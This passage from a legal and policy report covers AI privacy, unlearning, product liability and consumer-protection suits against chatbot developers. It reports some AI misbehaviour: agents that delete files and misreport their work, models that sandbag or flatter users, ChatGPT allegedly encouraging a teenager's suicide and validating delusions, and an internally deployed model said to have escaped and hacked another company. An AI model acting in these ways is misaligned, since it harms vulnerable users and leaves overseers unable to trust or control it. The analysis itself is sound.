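Suppose that a model trained without Anna's medical record would have a 1% chance of stating her diagnosis correctly, by luck. If the developer adds her record, that chance can rise to at most 1.1% at ε = 0.1, 2.7% at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 3. At ε = 8 the limit is above 100%, so it gives Anna no protection. The limit also rises with the number of records that mention the diagnosis. If there are ten and the developer has protected each at ε = 0.1, the total is ε = 1 and the limit is again 2.7%. If the developer has protected each at ε = 1, the total is ε = 10, which gives Anna no useful guarantee.

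Developers usually achieve this by capping the influence of each training example and adding random noise to every update of the model's weights. Most use a slightly weaker definition that adds a tiny probability, δ, to the right-hand side. The noise makes the model perform worse. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained from scratch with ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models of similar size from five years earlier. Because the guarantee covers each sequence rather than each person, the model can still learn facts that appear in many sequences.

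The EDPB names differential privacy as a technique that regulators should look for but sets no maximum ε, so a developer could advertise differential privacy with an ε so high that it protects almost nobody. The technique also does not make a model's output about people more accurate, since a model that has learned very little about a person may still invent details about them.

### Does unlearning remove anything?

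*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that "unlearning" can mean either removing the influence of particular training data from a model or suppressing particular content in its answers. The reliable way to remove the data's influence is to delete the data from the dataset and retrain the model, which is usually far too expensive to do for one person. Cheaper methods with the same guarantee exist, but the developer must plan for them before training, and they don't yet work well for large generative models. Most of what researchers call unlearning in generative AI is therefore suppression.

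Even complete removal of a person's data would not guarantee privacy. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer that deletes a person's records and then retrains its model. The new model has still learned from data about similar people, so if a user types in the person's address and demographic details, it may correctly infer something about the person's health. Deleting the records might satisfy a request based on lack of consent, because the model no longer uses them, but the model could still reveal the person's health information.

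Their paper is conceptual, but experiments support the worry about suppression. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied unlearning methods to a set of facts, retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. They chose the facts so that knowing one gave no clue to another. Accuracy on the facts left out of retraining returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so most of the information must have stayed in the weights.

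An attacker may not need to retrain a model to recover what it was made to unlearn. Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, stored the weights at lower precision, as people routinely do to run a model on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge remained at full precision and 83% after compression to four bits. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and compresses it to fit their hardware could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

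Later work is more encouraging. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote, Infanger and colleagues (2025) damaged the weights of a copy of an unlearned model, then trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model's answers. The copy recovered the useful behavior but little of the knowledge that unlearning had hidden. In some tests it resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained without the data, using 60–80% as much computation. This could make sense for a large batch of deletions, but no company will use that much computation for a single request.

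Whether suppression is enough depends on what a regulator regards as the violation. If the violation is the presence of data in the weights, the experiments suggest that most unlearning falls short. The precedent for search engines is more lenient. As Bogen and colleagues recount, the EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that Google had to hide certain results from searches in EU countries but did not have to delete the underlying information. If regulators treat chatbots like search engines, developers will build blocklists and have little reason to remove the data. But a blocklist, like a copyright filter, requires the company to keep the information it is supposed to block.

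### False statements about named people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It produced a false story that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story included his real home town and the right number of sons. In a complaint to Norway's regulator, the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) argues that OpenAI violated the duty of accuracy. It wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the answer, fine-tune the model so that it stops producing false information about Holmen, and pay a fine.

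According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said the false answer about Holmen came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. ChatGPT can now search the web, and it no longer calls Holmen a murderer. But noyb believes the false information remains in the system (Dawn, 2025), and nobody outside OpenAI can easily check this. The model may never have stored the claim, but instead assembled it from a few true details and a common type of news story. In that case there is no training record to delete and no obvious target for unlearning.

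An earlier noyb complaint, filed in Austria in 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (The Star, 2024) reports that, according to noyb, OpenAI said correction was impossible. noyb also objected that the chatbot had guessed instead of telling users that it lacked the data. A model that tells users when it lacks data about private individuals would satisfy the duty of accuracy without storing anything about them, and doing the same on other subjects would make it more trustworthy there too.

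OpenAI has made narrower changes. It told the Canadian regulators that after a person requests a correction, it can steer ChatGPT to search the web when users ask about that person. It can also block one detail about a public figure without blocking everything else. For GPT-5 it added factuality tests, in some of which the model writes biographies of notable people. The biography tests would not have caught the error about Holmen, who is not notable.

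Both complaints have moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI's European subsidiary is in Dublin. The Holmen complaint was still pending in late November 2026, according to noyb. The Austrian complaint was also pending when noyb last updated its case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, in 2025. Regulators have therefore not yet decided in either case what a developer must do about a false answer.

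### Enforcement so far

Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted first. It banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023 and lifted the ban in April after ordering changes. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, alleging among other things that the company had no valid legal basis for training on personal data, had told people too little about it and had no system for checking users' ages. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026) and annulled it a year later.

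The judge held that Italy's regulator, the Garante, had lost its authority over the case before it reached a decision, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the regulator in a company's home country leads cross-border cases, and Ireland had formally recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, object that Ireland may have no authority over conduct that ended before the subsidiary existed, in which case no regulator would. They suggest that a foreign developer could cancel pending fines by opening a European office at the right moment. As of June 2026 the Garante could still appeal, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

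In July 2026 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined the operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, for failings that included poor privacy notices and weak protection of minors. The fine was €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, enough to pay for only a small amount of engineering work.

Irish regulators have had more effect through negotiation. On December 4, the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several unnamed companies had dropped plans to train models on private emails and messages. The companies would have obtained the messages through AI agents that users connect to their accounts, probably without the knowledge of the people who wrote to those users. The regulator kept this data out of models before training, which avoids the problem of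 unlearning it later.

Canadian regulators reached different conclusions. The federal regulator accepted OpenAI's new measures and declared the matter conditionally resolved. The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta concluded that OpenAI has not obtained, and cannot obtain, the consent that their statutes require for scraped data. No filter or unlearning method can supply that consent, so those two findings give OpenAI little guidance about what to build.

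The United States has the clearest examples of orders to destroy models, although they concern much smaller systems than ChatGPT. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, and required it to delete the resulting models and algorithms. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent, and to pay $1.5 million. Losing a model can cost a large developer far more than that penalty. The cheapest protection is to record where every dataset came from and which models were trained on it, so that the company can exclude doubtful data before a training run.

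OpenAI now also faces a proposed class action over its acquisition of children's data. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a mother and her two children filed the case, *Doe v. OpenAI*, in federal court in Northern California on October 13, 2026. Several states made related claims the next day. It is too early to tell what a court would order, but the case gives developers a reason to identify underage users and leave their conversations out of training.

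### Privacy and safety logs

A developer that wants to catch misuse needs records of how people use its models, because someone who spreads a cyberattack over 40 conversations may look harmless in each one. Records also help with alignment-relevant harms. If an agent deletes a customer's files and misreports what it did, engineers need logs to find out what happened and whether it has happened to other customers.

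Those logs contain a lot of personal data, and the GDPR's storage limitation rule allows companies to keep such data only as long as the purpose requires. The Canadian regulators faulted OpenAI for releasing models without a final retention policy. They were concerned mainly with training data, but a firm that kept every conversation forever in case it proved useful for safety would invite the same criticism.

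The best-known dispute over ChatGPT logs arose from a copyright case, *New York Times v. OpenAI*, and had nothing to do with safety. The publishers wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had told its users. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete, including those it had to delete at users' request or under privacy laws. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. It objected that the order broke its promises to users, but Judge Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new logs ended that September.

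During those months, copyright litigation forced OpenAI to keep chats that privacy law would ordinarily have required it to delete. This did little for safety, because monitoring requires permission to search logs as well as to keep them. OpenAI stored the chats separately and let only a small legal and security team access them, to comply with the order.

Privacy law does let firms process and keep some personal data for security and research. A recital to the GDPR recognizes processing for network and information security as a legitimate interest, to the extent that it is strictly necessary and proportionate. The European Data Protection Board lists fraud detection and better threat detection as examples of interests that may qualify. California lets a business refuse a deletion request if it reasonably needs the data for security. The GDPR also allows longer storage for scientific research,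 with safeguards.

These exceptions fit some safety work better than others. Logs of an agent breaking into a server clearly concern security. Logs of a model flattering a lonely user, or quietly doing worse work than it could, are harder to classify as security data, so a developer would have to justify keeping them on research grounds or under the general balancing test. Using the logs to correct the model is a separate issue from keeping them. The Irish statement addresses training and does not rule out monitoring, but if an agent misbehaves inside someone's mailbox, the developer probably can't train on those emails to prevent a repeat.

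As a compromise, a company can keep most conversations briefly and suspicious ones for longer. Anthropic's 2025 privacy policy allowed it to keep conversations that its safety classifiers had flagged for up to two years. This approach works well for known kinds of misuse but badly for misaligned behavior that nobody has yet learned to recognize. The classifiers won't flag that behavior, and the company may have deleted the examples by the time researchers know what to look for.

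## Product liability and safer chatbot design

Copyright and privacy law give a family little to sue over when a chatbot encourages their teenager to kill himself, because the chatbot may not have copied a book or revealed personal data. Since 2024, families in this position have relied mainly on product liability. To prove a design defect, they have to persuade a court that the company should have built the chatbot differently, so their complaints describe missing safety features in unusual detail.

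### What counts as a defect

*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces the modern product liability tests to mass production. In the mid-20th century, most cases concerned a single faulty item, such as a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. Under the consumer-expectations test, courts made the manufacturer pay if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, even if the manufacturer had taken all reasonable care.

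The test works less well for a product that is built exactly as its maker planned. For design defects, most American courts now use some form of risk-utility test, which weighs the design's benefits against its dangers. Under an influential 1998 summary of the law, the plaintiff must also identify a reasonable alternative design, but Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted that stricter version.

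California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, lets plaintiffs use either test, but its courts reserve the consumer-expectations test for cases in which people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Most people would probably agree that a chatbot should not help a child plan a suicide, but they may have no settled expectation about how it should respond to a sad adult.

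The risk-utility test in California favors plaintiffs in one important way. Under the standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the plaintiff must show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The manufacturer must then prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. Jurors consider five factors:

- how serious the potential harm is
- how likely it is
- whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture
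- what the safer design would cost
- what disadvantages it would have

This is close to Shavell's test of whether a mitigation is cost-justified, except that nobody knows most of the numbers for a chatbot. Because the manufacturer has the burden of proof, that uncertainty counts against it.

A plaintiff can also claim failure to warn. In California, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew about or could have discovered from the scientific knowledge of the time. The plaintiff must show that a warning would have made a difference, which is often hard, so some courts presume that people heed adequate warnings. The cheapest response to such a claim is to add a notice warning users, for example, that safeguards weaken in long conversations. This might lead parents to supervise a child more closely, but it would probably do little for a teenager already in crisis.

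### Is a chatbot a product?

These tests apply only if the chatbot is a product. The first major ruling on that question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed.

Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in it. The lack of an age check is clearly part of the app's design. The tone of a chatbot's answers is harder to classify, because it comes from training choices but reaches the user as words. If other judges draw the same line, developers will have a clearer incentive to add age checks, time limits and reporting tools than to change how the model talks.

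The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Conway wrote that they had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech," Futurism reported. She declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage but left the question open. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Claims also survived against the company's two founders and Google, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers.

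The ruling has limited authority. Conway was a trial judge applying Florida law, and at that stage she had to assume Garcia's factual allegations were true. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

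Courts have split over other software. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court decision that classified the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California accepted that certain design features of social media platforms could be products, while a California state judge held that the platforms themselves were not. The state judge still allowed negligence claims to continue.

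The largest group of chatbot cases is now in California's state courts. A February 2026 order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought *Shamblin v. OpenAI* and other suits against OpenAI before one court for pretrial work as proceeding No. 5431. The proceeding began with twelve cases, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and had grown to 33 by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Focal News describes whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central legal question in the cases. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. The court does not appear to have ruled on the point.

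A murder-suicide in Connecticut has put the same issue before a federal court. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco state court, alleging that ChatGPT was a defective product that "validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother" (Fortune, 2025). A separate federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns Soelberg's own death.

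OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the federal suit because of the state case, but Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, because the state case centers on the killing and the federal case on the suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). He wrote that federal courts frequently handle product liability questions, "especially about new technology," as quoted by Hagens Berman, the law firm that brought the federal suit. His order did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, and no later ruling in the case appears to have done so. The two courts could eventually give different answers about the same chatbot and user.

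### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March. It alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to help write a suicide note. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

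Much of the Raines' design claim concerns OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT's behavior. In 2022 the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed the model to give users in distress space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation." In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The Raines allege that the company made these changes to keep people engaged. They also object to ChatGPT's memory, displays of empathy and tendency to agree with users.

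The rules are more ambiguous than this account suggests. The 2022 version defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not obviously include every conversation with a suicidal person. Later versions required the model to offer crisis resources and encourage people to seek support, and the 2025 version also prohibited it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If ChatGPT behaved as the Raines describe, it probably broke some of OpenAI's rules while following others. The defect might then lie in the training meant to make the model follow the rules, or in contradictions between the rules.

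The lawyers also criticize OpenAI's testing, citing results the company published in August 2025. In those results, GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% of the time in tests with several rounds of conversation. The two tests may have differed in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" in long exchanges. Any developer that wants to defend its chatbot's design now has good reason to test hours-long conversations.

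OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had violated the company's terms of use, which required parental consent for minors and prohibited users from bypassing safeguards.

The causation argument is serious because the jury will have to judge what would have happened without the chatbot. The terms of use are a weaker defense, since product liability covers foreseeable misuse and it is unsurprising that a teenager would ignore them. The 100 referrals could help either side, because they suggest that ChatGPT detected the danger but also that repeating the same advice was not working.

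### Weighing a rule that ends conversations

One safer design the Raines propose is a hard stop, in which ChatGPT ends a conversation about suicide. A milder version would interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help. Each side has a strong case on some of the five risk-utility factors.

The harm is indisputably serious, but its likelihood is much harder to assess. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most of them survive, and some of those who die would have died without ever using a chatbot. Jurors need to know roughly how many deaths the missing feature would have prevented, but nobody has a good estimate.

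The evidence on feasibility is unusually detailed. Of Adam's 377 flagged messages, 181 allegedly scored above 50% for self-harm and 23 scored above 90%, so a stop set at either threshold would have triggered many times. However, Edelson PC reports that the system gave a score of 0% to the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations for suicide. A stop that judged each message separately would have missed it. The lawyers say OpenAI could also have analyzed whole conversations, which would have revealed the pattern.

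The cost depends on what happens after the stop. OpenAI was already scoring every message, so an automatic interruption would add little expense, but human review would add a lot. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of 1.2 million people a week, the company would need 100,000 hours of review a week, or 2,500 full-time staff. It could reduce that number by reviewing only the most urgent cases, but it would then rely on the same imperfect scores to find them.

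OpenAI's best argument is that the stop would have disadvantages for some users. A person who has confided only in a chatbot might feel abandoned if it suddenly refused to talk. The stop would also interrupt novelists, nurses and bereaved relatives. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in October 2025 that earlier restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many people who had no mental health problems.

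Interrupting the conversation has fewer drawbacks than ending it. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it is not human and directing the person to someone they trust or a crisis line. A narrower design would let ChatGPT continue the conversation but refuse any technical help with a suicide method. This is probably the Raines' strongest alternative design under the risk-utility test, because it would barely affect ordinary users and would still give a suicidal person a response.

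### A copyright safeguard as evidence of a safer design

The Raines also allege that OpenAI could have used the same kind of blocking for self-harm that it uses for copyrighted text, and chose not to. When users ask for the full text of *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, ChatGPT refuses and says the book is under copyright.

Part of their evidence comes from copyright litigation. At a June 2025 hearing in one of those cases, OpenAI described its safeguards, including blocking copyrighted text and refusing dangerous requests. Edelson PC cites the transcript as evidence of how the company could have protected a teenager.

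Copyright law can give a developer a reason to build a safeguard that product liability plaintiffs later use as a benchmark, because feasibility is a separate factor in the risk-utility test. A plaintiff usually hires an expert to sketch a safer design, and the manufacturer replies that the design is untested or too expensive. That reply is much less convincing if the manufacturer already uses a similar safeguard in the same product, even if it built the safeguard for a different reason.

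The comparison with copyright filters is weaker on accuracy and on the harm a refusal can do. A copyright filter can check an answer against a known text, but recognizing suicidal intent requires judgment about what a person means. Refusing to provide song lyrics annoys a user, but cutting off a suicidal user might put them in more danger. OpenAI's refusals of other dangerous requests, such as instructions for making poison, are a closer match.

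The lawyers say that OpenAI's February 2025 rules listed copyrighted material as disallowed content but left self-harm off the list. That detail is also doubtful, because the passage they reproduce from the rules does not mention copyright. The claim that OpenAI deliberately protected publishers better than children remains an allegation, and OpenAI denies liability.

If courts accept the comparison, a company's general counsel will have to consider where else a plaintiff could argue that each new safeguard was needed. The easiest response would be to extend existing safeguards to similar dangers. A company might instead avoid building a safeguard that plaintiffs could cite against it, but the threat of statutory damages makes that unlikely for copyright filters.

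### What the companies added

Character.AI and OpenAI announced the following features between 2024 and 2026:

| Date | Company | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | A pop-up that directs users to a suicide hotline when they type certain phrases |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | A separate, more restricted model for users under 18 |
| March 2025 | Character.AI | Weekly summaries of a teenager's activity for parents |
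| September 2025 | OpenAI | Crisis routing, which sends sensitive conversations to a model that reasons before answering |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, including quiet hours and alerts about possible self-harm |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | An end to open-ended chat for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction, with stricter content limits for users who appear to be minors |

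Several of these changes came soon after the Garcia and Raine suits, although the timing alone does not prove that the suits caused them. Most of the changes concern minors, who were the users in the best-known cases, and do little for adults such as Soelberg.

The Raines call OpenAI's parental controls superficial because parents have to find them and turn them on. They also cite a *Washington Post* reporter who got around the controls in minutes. They claim the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses self-harm, which conflicts with OpenAI's description. Age prediction partly addresses their objection that the protections are optional, since it doesn't depend on a parent turning it on.

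A newer case raises doubts about how well the features work together. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, after OpenAI had announced its three measures in the table. According to Focal News, his family alleges that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If that is true, the system may have failed to detect that a minor was in crisis, or detected it and done too little. In either case, OpenAI's mitigations would not have fully achieved the safety property.

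A company that improves its product after an injury might worry that the change will be used as evidence against it. American courts generally exclude such evidence to avoid discouraging repairs. But California's highest court held in 1974 that the state's rule does not apply to strict product liability, so the families suing there may be able to cite features that OpenAI added later. In federal court, they could not use those features to prove a defect, but they could use them to show that a safer design was feasible if OpenAI disputed it. These limits do not apply to the copyright safeguards, because OpenAI already had those when Adam was using ChatGPT.

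### Harms before a sale, and harms to bystanders

Ramakrishnan doubts that product liability should be the main law for AI developers. His most important objection is that the doctrine covers only products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed commercially. If a thief steals a model's weights from a careless developer and uses the model to kill people, the victims have no product liability claim. The same is true if someone steals a copy that the developer gave to an outside tester. The doctrine also very likely excludes a model released for free with no commercial motive.

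The requirement also excludes internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model within the company without selling or releasing it. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer using an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards. The model encourages a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. The brother could sue in negligence but not in product liability, because the developer never distributed the model. Ramakrishnan reports that one internally deployed model has already escaped and hacked into another company. Product liability therefore gives developers little reason to secure their weights or contain their experiments.

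His second objection is that the doctrine focuses jurors on the finished product rather than on how the company tested and monitored it. Training finds a model's weights by automated trial and error, so a dangerous tendency may not correspond to anything an engineer designed. Some safeguards are also outside the product, such as employees who review suspicious use flagged by software. The right amount of human review depends on how good the software is, but in a design claim jurors would examine only the software.

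*Raine* involves both product design and company conduct. OpenAI's instruction to its chatbot not to quit a conversation fits naturally into a design claim. The family also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week so that it could release GPT-4o a day before a Google event. That allegation is mainly about the company's conduct, and the family's lawyers include it in the negligence claim as well.

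Ramakrishnan's third objection is that product liability still favors consumers over bystanders, even though bystanders can sue. He cites a case brought by people injured when someone turned fertilizer into a bomb. The court dismissed their design claim because they could not show that the fertilizer "was less safe than would be expected by a farmer," a test that ignored the victims' own expectations. He also worries that this kind of reasoning can extend to negligence claims.

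The choice of test could matter in the Connecticut cases. Soelberg was a user, so the consumer-expectations test suits the claim over his death fairly well. His mother was a bystander, and her estate may do better with the risk-utility test. The interests of consumers and bystanders would conflict more over an open-weight model that could help someone start a pandemic. Extra training might prevent that, but it would also make the model less useful to legitimate biologists, who are its consumers.

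Sharkey is more optimistic about product liability. She argues that the doctrine has adapted to new technologies before, including cars and mass-produced goods. In her view, courts should treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a large scale. She also thinks lawsuits produce information that regulators need. Her main example is prescription drugs, since some of their dangers appear only after many different people have taken them. Lawsuits give manufacturers a reason to keep looking for those dangers and report them.

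Sharkey also points out that a manufacturer's duties can continue after the sale, so testing a model before release and documenting the results is not enough if new dangers emerge once people use it. Makers of components can be liable too, which may include a company that supplies a model for someone else's app. She discusses a Supreme Court case in which a manufacturer sold equipment without asbestos and other companies' asbestos parts were later added to it. The Court held that the manufacturer could still have a duty to warn. By analogy, a company might have to warn or add safeguards if it learns that people are modifying its image generator to produce sexual images of children.

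These continuing duties partly answer Ramakrishnan's objection about monitoring. They do not help with a model that is never released, because Sharkey's argument assumes a product on the market. Her case is strong for consumer chatbots, and Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for especially alarming behavior, such as validating a user's clearly psychotic delusions. But his objection seems decisive for dangers that arise before release, unless courts greatly expand the doctrine.

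### The European Union's new directive

The EU has largely settled whether software counts as a product, a question American courts are still arguing about. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly covers software and AI systems, except free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which left the status of software unclear, although a substantial modification can bring them under the new one.

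A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This wording covers bystanders more naturally than the American consumer-expectations test does, a point Ramakrishnan makes about similar language in the 1985 directive. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

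The rules on evidence could matter as much as the definition. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can help in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the company fails to disclose that evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.
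- The court must also presume a defect if the product violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption, but it will need good records of its tests, updates and incidents to do so. The directive therefore gives companies a reason to keep such records as well as to design safer products. A company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defense could be important for kinds of AI misbehavior that researchers cannot yet detect, though member states may limit it.

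Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain losses. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was used only for work, and loss of data, unless the data was used professionally. It excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. Privacy violations and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own either. A family may have a claim if an AI agent deletes its photographs, but the victim will have to rely on other law if the agent deletes a company's customer database or empties someone's bank account.

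The directive may also go further than American law on internal deployment, because its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. But a company can avoid liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Courts will have to decide whether using an unreleased model inside a laboratory counts as putting it into service.

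## Consumer protection law and claims about safety

A state that sues over a false safety claim can win penalties without proving that the claim hurt anyone, whereas a family that sues over a defective chatbot has to prove that the defect helped cause an injury. The state's case depends on what the company told the public, so two developers with identical chatbots face different risks if only one advertised its chatbot as safe. Between June and October 2026, ten states brought cases of this kind against OpenAI.

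### What makes a practice deceptive or unfair

The FTC judges whether a claim is deceptive by how a reasonable member of its intended audience would understand it, such as a reasonable parent if the claim is aimed at parents. A claim can be deceptive even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone. The company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and if it says tests support the claim, it must have those tests. The main exception is for vague boasts that nobody would rely on, such as "the world's favorite chatbot."

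A practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing about it, because the federal test concerns injury to consumers. Most states have similar statutes, and some go further. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on both the federal test and an older one, which covers practices that offend public policy and are "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers." In 1994, Congress stopped the FTC from relying mainly on public policy to find a practice unfair.

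A state can often sue under consumer protection law without showing that anyone was injured, because a company breaks the law once it makes a statement that is likely to mislead. Legislatures let attorneys general enforce these laws for the public, and civil penalties punish the company instead of compensating a victim. Florida therefore doesn't have to find a parent who read an advertisement, believed it and lost a child as a result. Some of its other claims would need more proof, such as fraudulent misrepresentation, which requires that consumers relied on what OpenAI said.

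Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends on how a court counts violations. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13. The maximum would be $200 million if a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, and $20 billion if it counted one for each of two million users. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

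In Shavell's terms, these statutes increase the chance that a firm is held liable, because the state has less to prove. They also decouple the amount a firm must pay from the harm it caused, as statutory damages do in copyright.

### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida sued first, on June 1. Eight states followed with separate suits on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, many of which echo earlier claims against Meta. Texas sued on October 23. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), its petition shares some phrases word for word with Florida's complaint.

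| | Florida | Eight states | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main statutes | Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | State consumer protection laws, with privacy claims in some suits | Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a law protecting children online |
| Claims allegedly false | ChatGPT is safe, reliable and adequately tested | ChatGPT is safe, trustworthy and reliable | ChatGPT is safe and reliable |
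| Main harms cited | Suicide, shootings, dangerous medical advice, addiction, cognitive decline | Suicide, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice, computer crimes by agents | Self-harm and content unsuitable for children |
| Orders sought | No ChatGPT for minors, no new models without outside guardrails | Changes to ChatGPT and, in some suits, limits on self-improving models | No ChatGPT for minors, independent safety reviews |

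Some of the challenged statements are specific, such as OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." Florida objects to that claim and, like the Raines, criticizes the parental controls for being optional. Other statements are much vaguer, such as OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission," which a court might treat as a boast or an aspiration instead of a factual claim.

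Florida also argues that ChatGPT misrepresents itself as having human characteristics when it uses first-person pronouns and emotional language. To fix that, OpenAI would have to change how the model talks rather than edit an advertisement.

The states also object to OpenAI's promises about research. According to the Florida Attorney General, the company pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on aligning highly capable AI, but gave the team only 1–2%. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states cite this pledge as part of a façade of safety, along with OpenAI's nonprofit origins and the age ratings it claimed for its app. If courts agree, a developer that publicly commits to safety research will have a legal reason to keep that commitment. Other developers may stop making such commitments.

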